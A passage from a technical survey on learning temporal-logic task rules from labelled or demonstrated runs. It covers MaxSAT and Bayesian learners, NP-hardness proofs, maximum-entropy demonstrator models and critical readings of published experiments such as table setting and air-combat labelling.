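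Another method keeps Neider and Gavran's variables but replaces their SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard constraint and satisfies as many soft ones as it can. The constraints on the form of the formula are hard, and the requirements that accepted traces satisfy it and rejected traces violate it are soft. For each n, the solver returns the formula of size n with the lowest loss, and the algorithm stops when that loss is at most the threshold κ.

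Even when every label is correct, the threshold can make the algorithm treat a correct demonstration as a mistake because doing so allows a shorter formula. Suppose the data are the three demonstrations and the two bowl-first runs, all labelled correctly, and κ = 0.2, which allows one error in five. The formula X p classifies every run correctly except the demonstration in which the person waited for an extra step. Its loss is exactly 0.2, so the algorithm returns X p, which has size two, and never reaches the size-four formulas, which include the right one.

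The learner can ignore rare violations for the same reason. If a person rejects 5 runs out of 100 and κ is 0.05, the formula p ∨ ¬p, which accepts every run, is within the allowed error. For safety rules, those five rejections may be the most valuable labels in the data. A learner could give them more weight, but someone would first have to decide which labels are likely to be correct.

### Traces that the sensors misrecorded

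Fahim and colleagues extend the MaxSAT approach to handle misrecorded traces. They group each recorded trace with all traces that differ from it in at most k proposition values (the Hamming distance), and the formula needs to fit only one trace in each group. An extra Boolean variable for each possible trace records whether the solver has selected it. Selecting at least one trace per group is a soft constraint, so the method also tolerates a fraction κ of groups in which the formula fits no trace.

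The groups grow quickly as k increases. A trace with ten steps and five propositions has 51 possible originals at k = 1 and 20,876 at k = 3, and the encoding needs truth variables for each of them.

Fahim and colleagues compared their method, in which the user names propositions that the formula must contain, with the MaxSAT learner of Gaglione and colleagues and with a version of that learner modified to use the same hint. They generated traces from known formulas and corrupted them at random. In one set of four tests, the original formula was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac), "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on at the next step". In three of these tests, their method returned G(ac → occupied), "the air conditioner runs only when the room is occupied", which reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. The fourth test took 73 seconds and produced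 a complicated formula with no clear relation to the original.

In the other six tests, the true formulas were common patterns. The method came closest when it learned ¬x₀ U x₁ instead of F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁), and x₀ U x₁ instead of F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁). These differ from the true formulas only on traces where x₁ never happens. In other tests the method dropped the temporal operator, learning ¬x₀ instead of G¬x₀ and x₀ instead of F x₀.

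None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to the true one. Fahim and colleagues conclude that their formulas are closer to it than those of the alternatives. This seems right for the unmodified MaxSAT learner, but the evidence is weaker for the modified learner, which returned the same formula as their method in four of the ten tests and was usually several times faster. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the user's hint. Fahim and colleagues also judge closeness by eye, leaving a numerical measure to future work, and call their results preliminary.

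### Why the problem is in NP

Theorists study the difficulty of this task through a yes-or-no question: given P, N and a number k, does some formula of size at most k separate P from N? A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.

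Here the proposed solution is a formula, and the check fills in a table like the one for X p, with one row for each subformula and one column for each step, starting from the smallest subformulas. The only complication is that k is written in binary, where 1,024 takes 11 digits, so a formula of size k could be exponentially longer than the input and take too long even to read. If the language includes X, "and", "or" and negation, the trivial formula has size polynomial in the size of the data, so there is no need to consider larger ones. The argument takes more work for smaller fragments, and *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives it for every combination of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ without negation.

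### Hiding a covering problem in a set of traces

Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for three fragments: X with ∧, F with ∧, and F and X with both ∧ and ∨. Their proof for X with ∧ is a reduction from set cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element.

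For example, suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are S₁ = {1, 2}, S₂ = {2, 3} and S₃ = {3}. The proof translates this example into traces in which exactly one of the letters a and b holds at each step, with steps counted from 1.

1. The only accepted trace is aaaa, with one step for each set and one extra step at the end.
2. Each element gives one rejected trace, with b at step i if the set Sᵢ contains the element and a everywhere else. Element 1 gives baaa, element 2 gives bbaa, and element 3 gives abba.
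3. One more rejected trace is aaab.
4. Any formula built from X and ∧ amounts to a list of steps with the letter required at each. The accepted trace has only a's, so the formula can only require a's. To reject aaab, it must require an a at step 4.
5. To reject baaa, the formula must require an a at some step where baaa has a b, which means choosing a set that contains element 1. The same holds for the other elements, so the chosen steps before the last one form a cover.

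The sets S₁ and S₂ cover everything and correspond to the formula a ∧ X(a ∧ XX a), which requires an a at steps 1, 2 and 4. In general, for ℓ sets, a cover with k sets corresponds to a formula of size ℓ + 1 + 2k. The size here is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, and no smaller formula works because no single set covers all three elements. An algorithm that always found the smallest formula quickly would therefore also find the smallest cover quickly. Because of the extra step at the end of the trace, every solution needs the same number of X operators, so solutions differ in size only by the number of sets they use.

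Mascle and colleagues extend the classification to all 32 combinations of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨. With a fixed alphabet, the problem can be solved in polynomial time unless formulas may use X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨. Any of these pairs makes it NP-complete, even if the alphabet has only two or three letters.

Their results don't cover "until". *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) shows that the problem is NP-complete for full LTL on infinite traces. The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of setting m variables to true or false so that every clause of a Boolean formula holds. All its traces repeat one set of propositions forever. On such traces, X φ, F φ and G φ have the same value as φ, and φ U ψ has the same value as ψ, so temporal operators don't help separate the traces.

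The reduction from satisfiability gives each variable x two propositions, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false". The only rejected trace repeats the empty set. For each variable, one accepted trace repeats the set of its two propositions, so the formula has to mention at least one of them to tell this trace from the rejected one. With m variables, that takes m propositions and m − 1 connectives to join them, which uses up the permitted size of 2m − 1. The formula therefore contains exactly one proposition for each variable, which gives a truth assignment. Further accepted traces, one for each clause, ensure that this assignment satisfies the clauses.

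### When the number of binary operators is bounded

Both proofs rely on formulas whose number of binary operators (∧, ∨, U and the like) grows with the input. If the learner may use at most a fixed number β of these operators, the problem is no longer hard, at least for infinite traces when size means the number of tree nodes and k is polynomial in the size of the data.

On infinite traces, X can move to the front past F, G and ¬, and repeated F's and G's collapse (FF is equivalent to F, and GFG to FG). Any string of unary operators therefore reduces to some number of X's, followed by nothing, F, G, FG or GF, and possibly a negation. For size k there are at most 10(k + 1) such strings. A formula with β binary operators has 2β + 1 places for these strings, so for fixed β the number of candidates is polynomial in k and in the number of propositions, and checking them all takes polynomial time.

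The table rule G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) has three binary operators, so the number of candidates can grow like the seventh power of k, which is polynomial but still slow to search. The finding still suggests that many everyday rules are far from the hard cases, which need long chains of conditions.

### Comparison with learning automata

Mascle and colleagues recount similar results, proved decades earlier, for deterministic finite automata, the state machines from the previous section. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits labelled examples is NP-hard. (His 1967 theorem on positive examples is a separate result, and holds however long the learner computes.) In 1993 Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fitting automaton whose size is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the smallest one.

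The smallest formula is easier to approximate in some fragments of temporal logic than in others. When a formula uses only X and ∧, its size is the last step it looks at plus two for each other step it tests. If the smallest formula looks as far as step L, its size is at least L, while a formula that tests every step up to L has size at most 3L − 2, which is less than three times as large. Mascle and colleagues use this in a polynomial-time algorithm, and prove that no such algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless P = NP. They also withdraw Fijalkow and Lagarde's 2021 claim that the best possible approximation factor grows with the logarithm of the number of traces. The 2021 proof only showed that the number of tested steps is hard to minimise, but the size of a formula also depends on the position of the last one.

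The logarithmic barrier holds for F and ∧ when the alphabet can grow with the input. Moving from automata to logic therefore helps in some fragments, but it doesn't remove the hardness.

### What hardness means for a learner

If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that returns the smallest formula on every input. Any tool that guarantees the smallest formula will therefore be slow on some inputs, and a fast tool has to drop that guarantee, support only part of the language or leave some inputs unhandled. Neider and Gavran's SAT method, Scarlet and Bolt each make a different choice.

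The problem is hard in the worst case, but Bolt solved 14,374 tasks, 92% of the benchmark, within a minute each. The running time of brute-force enumeration is proportional to the number of traces and to their length, but exponential in the size of the formula. With two letters and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, Fijalkow and Lagarde's count of the formulas grows about sevenfold with each additional node. Doubling the number of labelled runs doubles the work, while adding two nodes to the rule multiplies it by about fifty. When a person labels a few dozen runs of a short household task, both the number of runs and the size of the rule are small.

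The theorems also apply only to finding the smallest formula. Finding some formula that fits is easy, and so is checking one that a person or another program proposes. The theorems don't cover how many examples a learner needs, or whether the smallest formula is the intended one. A computer with unlimited speed would still return X p for the two table runs, because X p is the smallest formula that fits them.

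## Prior beliefs over formulas and Bayesian inference from demonstrations

A learner that looks for the smallest formula returns one answer, even when several formulas of the same size fit. A Bayesian learner gives every candidate formula a probability instead, so near-ties stay visible. It starts from a prior P(φ), its belief in each formula before the evidence. The likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability of the evidence D if φ is the true rule. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

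P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(ψ) · P(D | ψ)

The sum runs over all candidate formulas ψ and is the same for every φ, so it cancels when we compare two formulas. Their posterior odds are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Shah and colleagues apply this to temporal formulas, and the 2023 version of their model also learns from rejected runs.

### The template

Every candidate is a conjunction of clauses of three types:

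- G τ, where τ must always hold, such as "the wrists are clear of the centrepiece";
- π → F ω, where the subtask ω must eventually be complete if the condition π holds at the start, such as "if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon goes on the table";
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), where subtask 2 must wait for subtask 1 if subtask 1 is required.

These forms come from a catalogue of common verification properties that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published in 1999. The template has a clause for every ordered pair, including pairs implied by others. If the large plate precedes the small plate and the small plate precedes the bowl, the formula also contains the clause "large plate before bowl". A strict sequence of n subtasks therefore has n(n−1)/2 ordering clauses.

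### Drawing an order at random

The roughly 220 billion combinations are too many to assign each a prior probability by hand, so Shah and colleagues wrote short programs that generate random formulas. A formula's prior is the probability that the program generates it. The program includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, so a formula with G¬t is four times as probable before any demonstrations as the same formula without it.

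They tried three programs for the orderings:

- One chain. The program shuffles the subtasks, and the shuffled sequence is the required order.
- Sets of chains. It shuffles the subtasks and then cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. If the shuffle gives plate, bowl, fork and the only cut falls after the bowl, the plate must precede the bowl and the fork is free.
- Forests. It shuffles the subtasks and adds them one at a time to a collection of trees, in which each subtask must wait for everything above it. A new subtask joins an existing tree with a weight equal to the tree's size, or starts its own tree with a fixed weight N_new, which they set to 5. Inside a tree the program repeats the choice among the branches below the root. A forest can express "the plate first, then the bowl and the fork in either order", which sets of chains cannot.

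With only a plate and a bowl, the published settings give these prior probabilities:

| Prior | Plate first | Bowl first | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sets of chains | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Forests | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/6 |

The zero matters most because, if the order is free, a learner with the one-chain prior can never find that out. Bayes' rule multiplies the zero by the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the posterior is also zero. A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' 2018 paper asked why they did not merge the three priors by drawing from each with probability 1/3. That would put 38% on "no order" here and let the learner use the demonstrations to choose between the structures.

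### Why a satisfied clause doubles a formula's weight

The likelihood goes back to the size principle, which Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 1999 to explain how people learn concepts from a few positive examples. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the number game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong with them. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. The range contains 50 even numbers and six powers of two from 2 to 64. If someone picks examples at random from the concept, the pair has probability (1/50)² under "even numbers" and (1/6)² under "powers of two", so it is about 69 times as likely under the narrower concept. In general, a concept h with |h| members has likelihood (1/|h|)ᵏ for k examples that all belong to it, and zero if any does not (*Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, 2023).

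For formulas, |h| would be the number of acceptable executions, which depends on the world and the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues assume that both are unknown, so they base the likelihood on the number of clauses instead. A formula with N clauses allows 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses. If all are equally likely, random behaviour satisfies the whole formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. Their complexity-based likelihood of a satisfying demonstration is therefore proportional to 2ᴺ, so each extra clause that the demonstration satisfies doubles the formula's weight. The alternative, a complexity-independent likelihood, gives 1 − ε to a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε to one that does not, whatever the formula's length.

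Two candidate rules for the table are "both pieces arrive, no contact" (three clauses) and the same rule with "plate before bowl" added (four clauses). Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 against the rule with the ordering, as the forest prior gives when N_new is 2. The person then lays the table three times, plate first.

| Evidence | Odds, complexity-based | Odds, complexity-independent |
|---|---|---|
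| none | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| one plate-first run | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| two | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| three | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

Both rules accept all three runs, so the complexity-independent likelihood doesn't distinguish them and the odds stay at their prior value. Under the complexity-based likelihood, each run shifts the odds toward the rule that requires the plate first, because someone free to choose the order would be increasingly unlikely to have put it first every time. The odds would be the same if the demonstrator put the plate first only because of the cupboard habit.

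The prior matters a great deal with so little evidence. After three runs, the odds in favour are only 4 to 5 under the published forest prior, which starts at 1 to 10, but about 9 to 1 under the sets-of-chains prior, which starts at 7 to 6.

Doubling is also a rough estimate of how much a clause narrows the rule. The ordering clause cuts the acceptable four-step traces from 225 to 155, so an exact size principle would multiply the odds by only 1.45 per run, leaving them at about 3 to 4 after three runs. The exact factor for G¬t would be 16, since t must be absent at all four steps, but it also gets 2. The redundant F p and most of the ordering clauses in a long chain narrow nothing and still get 2. A strict sequence of eight pieces gets a factor of 2²⁸, or about 268 million, per demonstration, although one random ordering in 40,320 satisfies it. The likelihood therefore favours long chains.

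A rejected run mainly lowers the probability of formulas that accept it. Among formulas that correctly reject it, the likelihood is proportional to 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), where N is the number of clauses. This is 8/7 for three clauses and 16/15 for four, so a rejection slightly favours the looser formula.

### One bowl-first demonstration

If a demonstration that violates a formula had probability zero under that formula, a single mistake by the person would permanently rule out the correct formula. The noise parameter ε prevents this by giving such a demonstration a small likelihood. It treats all violations alike, however slight, whereas the approach of Fahim and colleagues looks for a few misrecorded values that could explain the mismatch.

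Shah and colleagues report setting ε so that one violating demonstration cancels the contribution of four satisfying ones. If this applies to each clause separately, a bowl-first run divides the odds of the ordering by 2⁴ = 16, so odds of 2 to 1 become 1 to 8. Three more plate-first runs restore even odds.

Their formula for ε appears to be harsher. It is 4 · ln 2 · M, where M is the largest number of clauses that the template allows. Here M is 4, so ε is about 11, which is too large for a probability but makes sense as a penalty on the log-likelihood. The rule with the ordering then gets e^−ε = 2⁻¹⁶ for the bowl-first run, while its rival gets its usual 2³. The odds fall from 2 to 1 to about 1 to 262,000, and it would take 18 more plate-first runs to make them even again. One of the experiments gives some evidence about which version the program used.

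### Sampling formulas instead of listing them

The learner can't compute the sum in Bayes' rule over billions of formulas, so it estimates the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates. At each step, the program proposes another formula and compares its posterior probability with the current formula's, which doesn't require the sum. If the proposed formula is more probable, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed formula's posterior probability divided by the current one's. If the odds favor the rule with the ordering 2 to 1, the walk always accepts a move to that rule and accepts a move back half the time, so it spends two thirds of its time there. The share of time spent at each formula estimates its posterior probability.

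(This acceptance rule assumes that the program proposes each move as often as its reverse. The worked example that Shah and colleagues publish draws its proposals from the prior and also keeps the prior in the ratio, which would count the prior twice.)

The model was written in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that carries out the sampling. Each run drew 10,000 samples, with 100 as a warm-up.

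### Synthetic missions

In the synthetic tests, a simulated agent crossed a plane, visited points of interest and avoided five threats, whose positions changed with each demonstration. Shah and colleagues knew the true formula and measured an inferred formula's similarity to it as the number of clauses the two share, divided by the number that appear in either.

In the first scenario, the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order. With the one-chain prior, the complexity-based likelihood recovered this rule better than the complexity-independent one, which left most of the probability on simple formulas that the prior already favoured. In the second scenario, three of five points had a fixed order and the other two could be visited at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both the sets-of-chains and the forest prior. In the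 third scenario, added in the 2023 version, the points could be visited in any order, and ten demonstrations were enough to make the true formula the most probable under both priors.

In the first scenario, the forest prior did not recover the complete order even with 30 demonstrations, while the sets-of-chains prior did. Shah and colleagues attribute the differences between the two priors to the forest prior's bias towards longer chains. The published settings imply the reverse, since they give a chain of four subtasks a probability of 34% under the sets-of-chains prior and 1 in 7,056 under the forest prior.

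The prior alone can't explain the failure either. Under the forest prior, the true order is 63,000 times less probable than no order at all, but over 30 demonstrations, leaving out even one ordering clause lowers a formula's likelihood by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, so an exact calculation would have found the true order. The sampler is the likelier cause. If it drew its proposals from the prior, it would propose the true order about once in 169,000 attempts, and it took 10,000 samples.

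Another reviewer objected that the 2018 experiments reported only one run each, even though people's demonstrations vary from one time to the next. The objection is stronger because the method's search is also random.

### Setting the dinner table

In some of the place settings for the 71 dinner-table demonstrations, the large plate, small plate and bowl were stacked, so the instructed order was also physically necessary. Marks on the table showed where each piece belonged.

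With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable in every test. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula contained an extra clause requiring the fork to come before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but 67 of the demonstrations followed it.

Under the harsh version of the noise parameter, the four exceptions should have ruled out the spurious clause. With eight pieces and one centrepiece, M is 37, so each violation divides a formula's likelihood by at least 2¹⁴⁸, while the 67 agreeing runs together multiply it by only 2⁶⁷. Under the milder version, the four exceptions together divide it by only 2¹⁶, so the formula with the spurious clause is strongly favoured. Either the program used a milder penalty than the printed one, or the sampler never reached the better formula.

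Shah and colleagues note that extra orderings over-constrain a task but do not produce incorrect behaviour. This is true for a robot that follows the learned rule in the same kitchen, but a monitor that used the rule to check people's work would have rejected four correctly set tables.

### Judging air-combat exercises

The third test had no known formula. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat missions with 18 friendly aircraft each. The learner received Boolean propositions such as "a strike aircraft came under fire" and the expert mission commander's labels for three objectives. In each of four rotations, it trained on 18 missions and predicted the labels of the other six. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the "achieved" and "failed" labels.

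| Objective | Recurrent networks | Transformer | Bayesian, sets of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Destroy the target in its time window | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

An earlier draft compared the Bayesian learner only with recurrent networks, which mostly predicted the most common label. The transformer beat the Bayesian learner on two of the three objectives. Shah and colleagues still conclude that their model matches the expert better than supervised learning does, but their scores support this only for the third objective.

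The formulas have a clearer advantage when the training data contain no failures. In that case, the transformer labelled every mission a success, while the Bayesian learner identified 63%, 100% and 63% of the failed missions for the three objectives. The Bayesian learner's F1 score was higher than the transformer's on the last two objectives but lower on air superiority (0.44 against 0.50). With only 24 missions in total, a few different outcomes could change any of these comparisons.

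Reading the learned formulas also reveals mistakes. The formula for destroying the target required the friendly side to shoot down every hostile aircraft, which is not part of the objective. The formula for limiting losses required the strike aircraft to release their weapons. Both things usually happened in successful missions, so the likelihood favored formulas with these clauses, as it did with the fork and the spoon. These formulas came from training on all 24 missions, and their F1 scores of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96 appear to be on the same missions, so the scores on unseen missions are a better guide to accuracy.

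### Run times and the comparison with TempLogIn

On a desktop computer, inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, a program by Kong, Jones and Belta that searches signal temporal logic formulas in order of length. With three clauses it finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas captured none of the required behaviours. With five or ten clauses it had not finished after 24 hours.

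The comparison shows that an exhaustive search by length does not reach rules with a dozen clauses. It is weaker evidence about Bayesian inference itself, because TempLogIn has to find its own propositions about the continuous signals, while the Bayesian learner received the right propositions and a template that contained the correct formula. However, TempLogIn needs negative examples, unlike the Bayesian learner.

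### Other sources of priors

The most familiar alternative is to make long formulas less probable. *CURI* (2020), a benchmark for learning logical concepts without temporal operators, gives a concept of length l a weight proportional to e^(−0.2·l) because people find longer Boolean concepts harder to learn. Adding "∧ (¬b U p)" to the table rule lengthens it by five symbols, which would multiply its weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Shah and colleagues' prior instead favors adding "always" and "eventually" clauses, which it includes with probability 0.8. This suits tasks in which most of the listed subtasks matter, but if many are irrelevant, the prior favors formulas with unnecessary requirements.

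A probabilistic grammar makes the preference for short formulas more flexible. Each rule for expanding a formula has a probability, and the prior of a formula is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. Raising the probability of the rule that produces "until" makes formulas about ordering more common without changing the other rules. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* fits such grammar parameters to people's judgements about visual patterns, and *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) also learns a prior from behavioural data. The same approach could work for household rules, given enough examples of the rules people have.

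Language models are a newer source of priors. In *LLM-BI* (2025), a model translated written beliefs into priors for an ordinary regression, and the posterior was nearly identical to the one from hand-written priors. But the 100 data points would have hidden most differences between reasonable priors. Three demonstrations of a task provide far less evidence, so a language model's guess that plates usually go under bowls could determine which formula the robot infers. That guess would help in most kitchens but mislead the robot in a house with different habits, where the person's demonstrations matter most.

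If the prior odds against the true ordering are a million to one, the complexity-based likelihood needs 20 demonstrations to bring them to even. An exact size principle, which multiplies the odds for the true ordering by 1.45 with each demonstration, needs 38. With the complexity-independent likelihood, no number of correct demonstrations is enough.

### Rules outside the template

A formula that the template can't express has a prior of zero, and this excludes some ordinary rules. Suppose both the plate and a placemat must go down before the bowl, in either order. In a forest, each subtask has at most one parent, so no forest can express this rule without also ordering the plate and the mat. If the person alternates between the two orders, "plate before bowl" and "mat before bowl" fit every run equally well, and the learner splits its belief evenly between them, though each is only half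 of the rule. The even split is at least a sign that the template may not be able to express the full rule.

Suppose the bowl must go on a plate or a mat. In half of the demonstrations, the plate is placed before the bowl and the mat after it. In the other half, the mat comes first and the plate last. The clauses "plate before bowl" and "mat before bowl" each fail in half of the demonstrations, so the posterior concentrates on "no order" as demonstrations accumulate. The learner will then accept a bowl on the bare table. Posterior probabilities only compare candidates with each other, so one candidate's probability can approach 1 even when every candidate is wrong. Adding a proposition for "a plate or a mat is down" would solve the problem, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

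*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) criticizes this dependence on given propositions. Its method learns a state machine with probabilistic transitions and infers the subgoals from the demonstrations, though it still needs assumptions about the task's structure. In 2023, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki kept the Bayesian model but varied the environment for the demonstrations so that the person's choices would distinguish between the remaining candidate formulas. In the table example, this could mean moving the bowls to the nearer cupboard.

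The complexity-based likelihood does not depend on what the person could have done. If the centrepiece was out of reach, three demonstrations still multiply the odds of G¬t by eight, although none of them could have violated the formula. Correcting this requires a model of the world's dynamics, as in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019).

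## Maximum-entropy models of the demonstrator

A learner with a model of the world can calculate a formula's random satisfaction rate, which is the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy it. Suppose the formula is G¬t, "never touch the centrepiece". If the centrepiece is out of reach, the rate is 1, and a run without contact is no evidence for the rule. If random movements would touch the centrepiece 95% of the time, the rate is 0.05, and a run without contact suggests that the person was avoiding it.

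### From the random rate to a likelihood

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn this idea into a likelihood using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, so that the model assumes as little else as possible. Here the only known fact is that the demonstrator satisfies φ with some probability d.

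Let P₀(ξ) be the probability that random actions produce the trace ξ. The maximum-entropy model is

P(ξ | φ) = P₀(ξ) · e^(λ·φ(ξ)) / Z

where φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The number λ is set so that the success rate comes out at d, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Because φ(ξ) has only two possible values, the model multiplies the P₀ probability of all satisfying traces by one constant and that of all violating traces by another. The satisfying traces have total probability r, the random satisfaction rate, under random actions, and must have total probability d in the model. So the first constant is d/r, and by the same reasoning the second is (1 − d)/(1 − r).

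P₀(ξ) is the same for every formula and drops out of comparisons. If N of m demonstrations satisfy φ, the log-likelihood relative to random behaviour is N · ln(d/r) + (m − N) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − r)). The learner doesn't know d, so it uses the observed rate N/m. The score of a formula is then

m · [d · ln(d/r) + (1 − d) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − r))]

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares two biased coins, one that comes up heads at rate d and the other at rate r.

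The KL divergence gives a formula and its negation the same score. If G¬t has a random rate of 0.05 and every demonstration satisfies it, the divergence is ln 20. Its negation, F t, has a random rate of 0.95 and no demonstration satisfies it, which also gives ln 20. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore require d ≥ r, meaning that the demonstrator satisfies the formula at least as often as chance, and give every other formula a score of zero.

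Suppose the person gives five demonstrations, and two formulas have random rates of 0.5 and 0.05.

| Random rate | Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 15.0 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 2 of 5 | 2.8 |

When all five runs satisfy both formulas, the stricter one is (0.5/0.05)⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. If one run violates the stricter formula, it is still about 430 times as likely as the looser one. It remains more likely with two violations but becomes less likely with three. Nobody has to label the faulty runs or choose a noise penalty by hand, as Shah and colleagues did when they set ε.

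When every run satisfies a formula, each run multiplies the formula's likelihood by 1/r. Adding a redundant clause such as F p doubles the complexity-based likelihood but leaves r, and so this likelihood, unchanged. But, as with the subset principle, the best formula is one that accepts only the demonstrated traces, unless the candidate formulas exclude it or a prior that favours short formulas outweighs its higher likelihood.

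### Searching from strict to loose

Counting the demonstrations that satisfy a formula is easy, but computing the random rate r exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, though simulation can estimate it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore try to compute as few random rates as possible.

If φ implies ψ, random actions satisfy φ at most as often as they satisfy ψ. So if the same demonstrations satisfy both, φ scores at least as high as ψ, and the learner can ignore ψ. In the table example, the learner needs to know how often random actions satisfy the intended rule, but not how often they satisfy the looser rule G¬t ∧ F p ∧ F b.

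The algorithm orders the candidates by implication and starts from "false", which accepts nothing. It moves to looser and looser formulas and counts the demonstrations that satisfy each one. If a formula one step stricter fits as many demonstrations, the algorithm skips the current one. Otherwise it computes the current formula's random rate r and keeps the formula if its score is the best so far. When the candidates form a single chain from strict to loose, binary search finds the strictest formula for each possible count, so the algorithm computes at most six random rates for five demonstrations.

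The test used the grid world in which a robot must dry itself before it recharges. The robot already had the rule "avoid lava and reach a recharging tile", and a person gave five demonstrations to convey the missing rule about water. A small grammar generated 930 candidate additions, including odd ones such as "the robot should be wet before it enters lava". The search computed 172 random rates in about 95 seconds and returned a rule equivalent to "do not recharge while wet": whenever the robot is on a recharging tile and has ever been in water, it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile.

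The robot could combine this rule with the old one using "and", and the combined rule still applied after the map changed, whereas a reward learned in the same world led the robot into lava. However, the test covered only one task in one small world, and the grammar contained the right answer. The 95 seconds also do not appear to include the time a SAT solver took to compare the formulas and order them by implication.

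### Lucky outcomes and careful choices

This first model depends only on whether a run satisfied the formula, which is a problem when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose the person can either go round the centrepiece, never touching it, or reach across it, touching it half the time. The rule is G¬t (never touch the centrepiece), and the person follows it with probability d = 0.9. Random actions follow it with probability r = 0.75.

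| What happens | Random actions | First model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes round | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| reaches across, no contact | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| reaches across, contact | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first model, the person reaches across 40% of the time and avoids contact in three quarters of these attempts, although the true chance is one half. The model raises the probability of every trace that ends well, including the lucky ones, as if the person could influence the outcome of the reach. A lucky reach and a careful detour also support the formula equally, since each is 1.2 times as likely under the model as under random actions.

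Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia correct this with maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010. It measures the entropy of each action given only what has happened so far, so the predicted person can't use information about the future. To succeed 90% of the time, this person can reach across only 20% of the time. A detour now multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.6, and a reach multiplies them by 0.4, whether or not it touches anything. The two models agree when the outcome of every action is certain.

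With the causal model, habits should also be weaker evidence for an ordering rule. If the plates are in the nearer cupboard and time is short, someone who may choose the order will often start with the plates, because that leaves more ways to finish. This makes a plate-first run more likely under "any order", but the run still gives the ordering rule some support because it is even more likely under that rule.

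### Working backwards from the end of the run

The causal model computes a policy, which is a probability for each action given the history ξ so far. It works backwards from the end, like the Bellman recursion that planners use to find optimal actions:

- at the end of the run, V(ξ) = λ if the trace satisfies φ, and 0 if not;
- Q(ξ, a) is the average of V over the possible outcomes of action a;
- before the end, V(ξ) = ln Σ e^Q(ξ, a), summed over the actions;
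- the person takes action a with probability e^(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ)).

The logarithm of the sum in the third step is a smoothed version of the maximum Q value, which an ordinary planner would use. The predicted person therefore usually picks good actions but sometimes worse ones. The rationality coefficient λ controls how often they pick the worse ones. Since a higher λ always raises the success rate, binary search can find the λ that gives the chosen success rate d.

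In the centrepiece example λ is 2.77. Going round has Q = 2.77, and reaching across has half that, 1.39, because it succeeds half the time. Since e^2.77 is about 16 and e^1.39 is about 4, the probabilities are 16/20 and 4/20, as in the table.

### Compressing the tree of histories

Because a rule can depend on the past, the recursion has to run over histories. These form a tree that branches at every action and every chance outcome. With four moves, two possible outcomes for each move and ten steps, the tree has 8¹⁰ leaves, about a billion.

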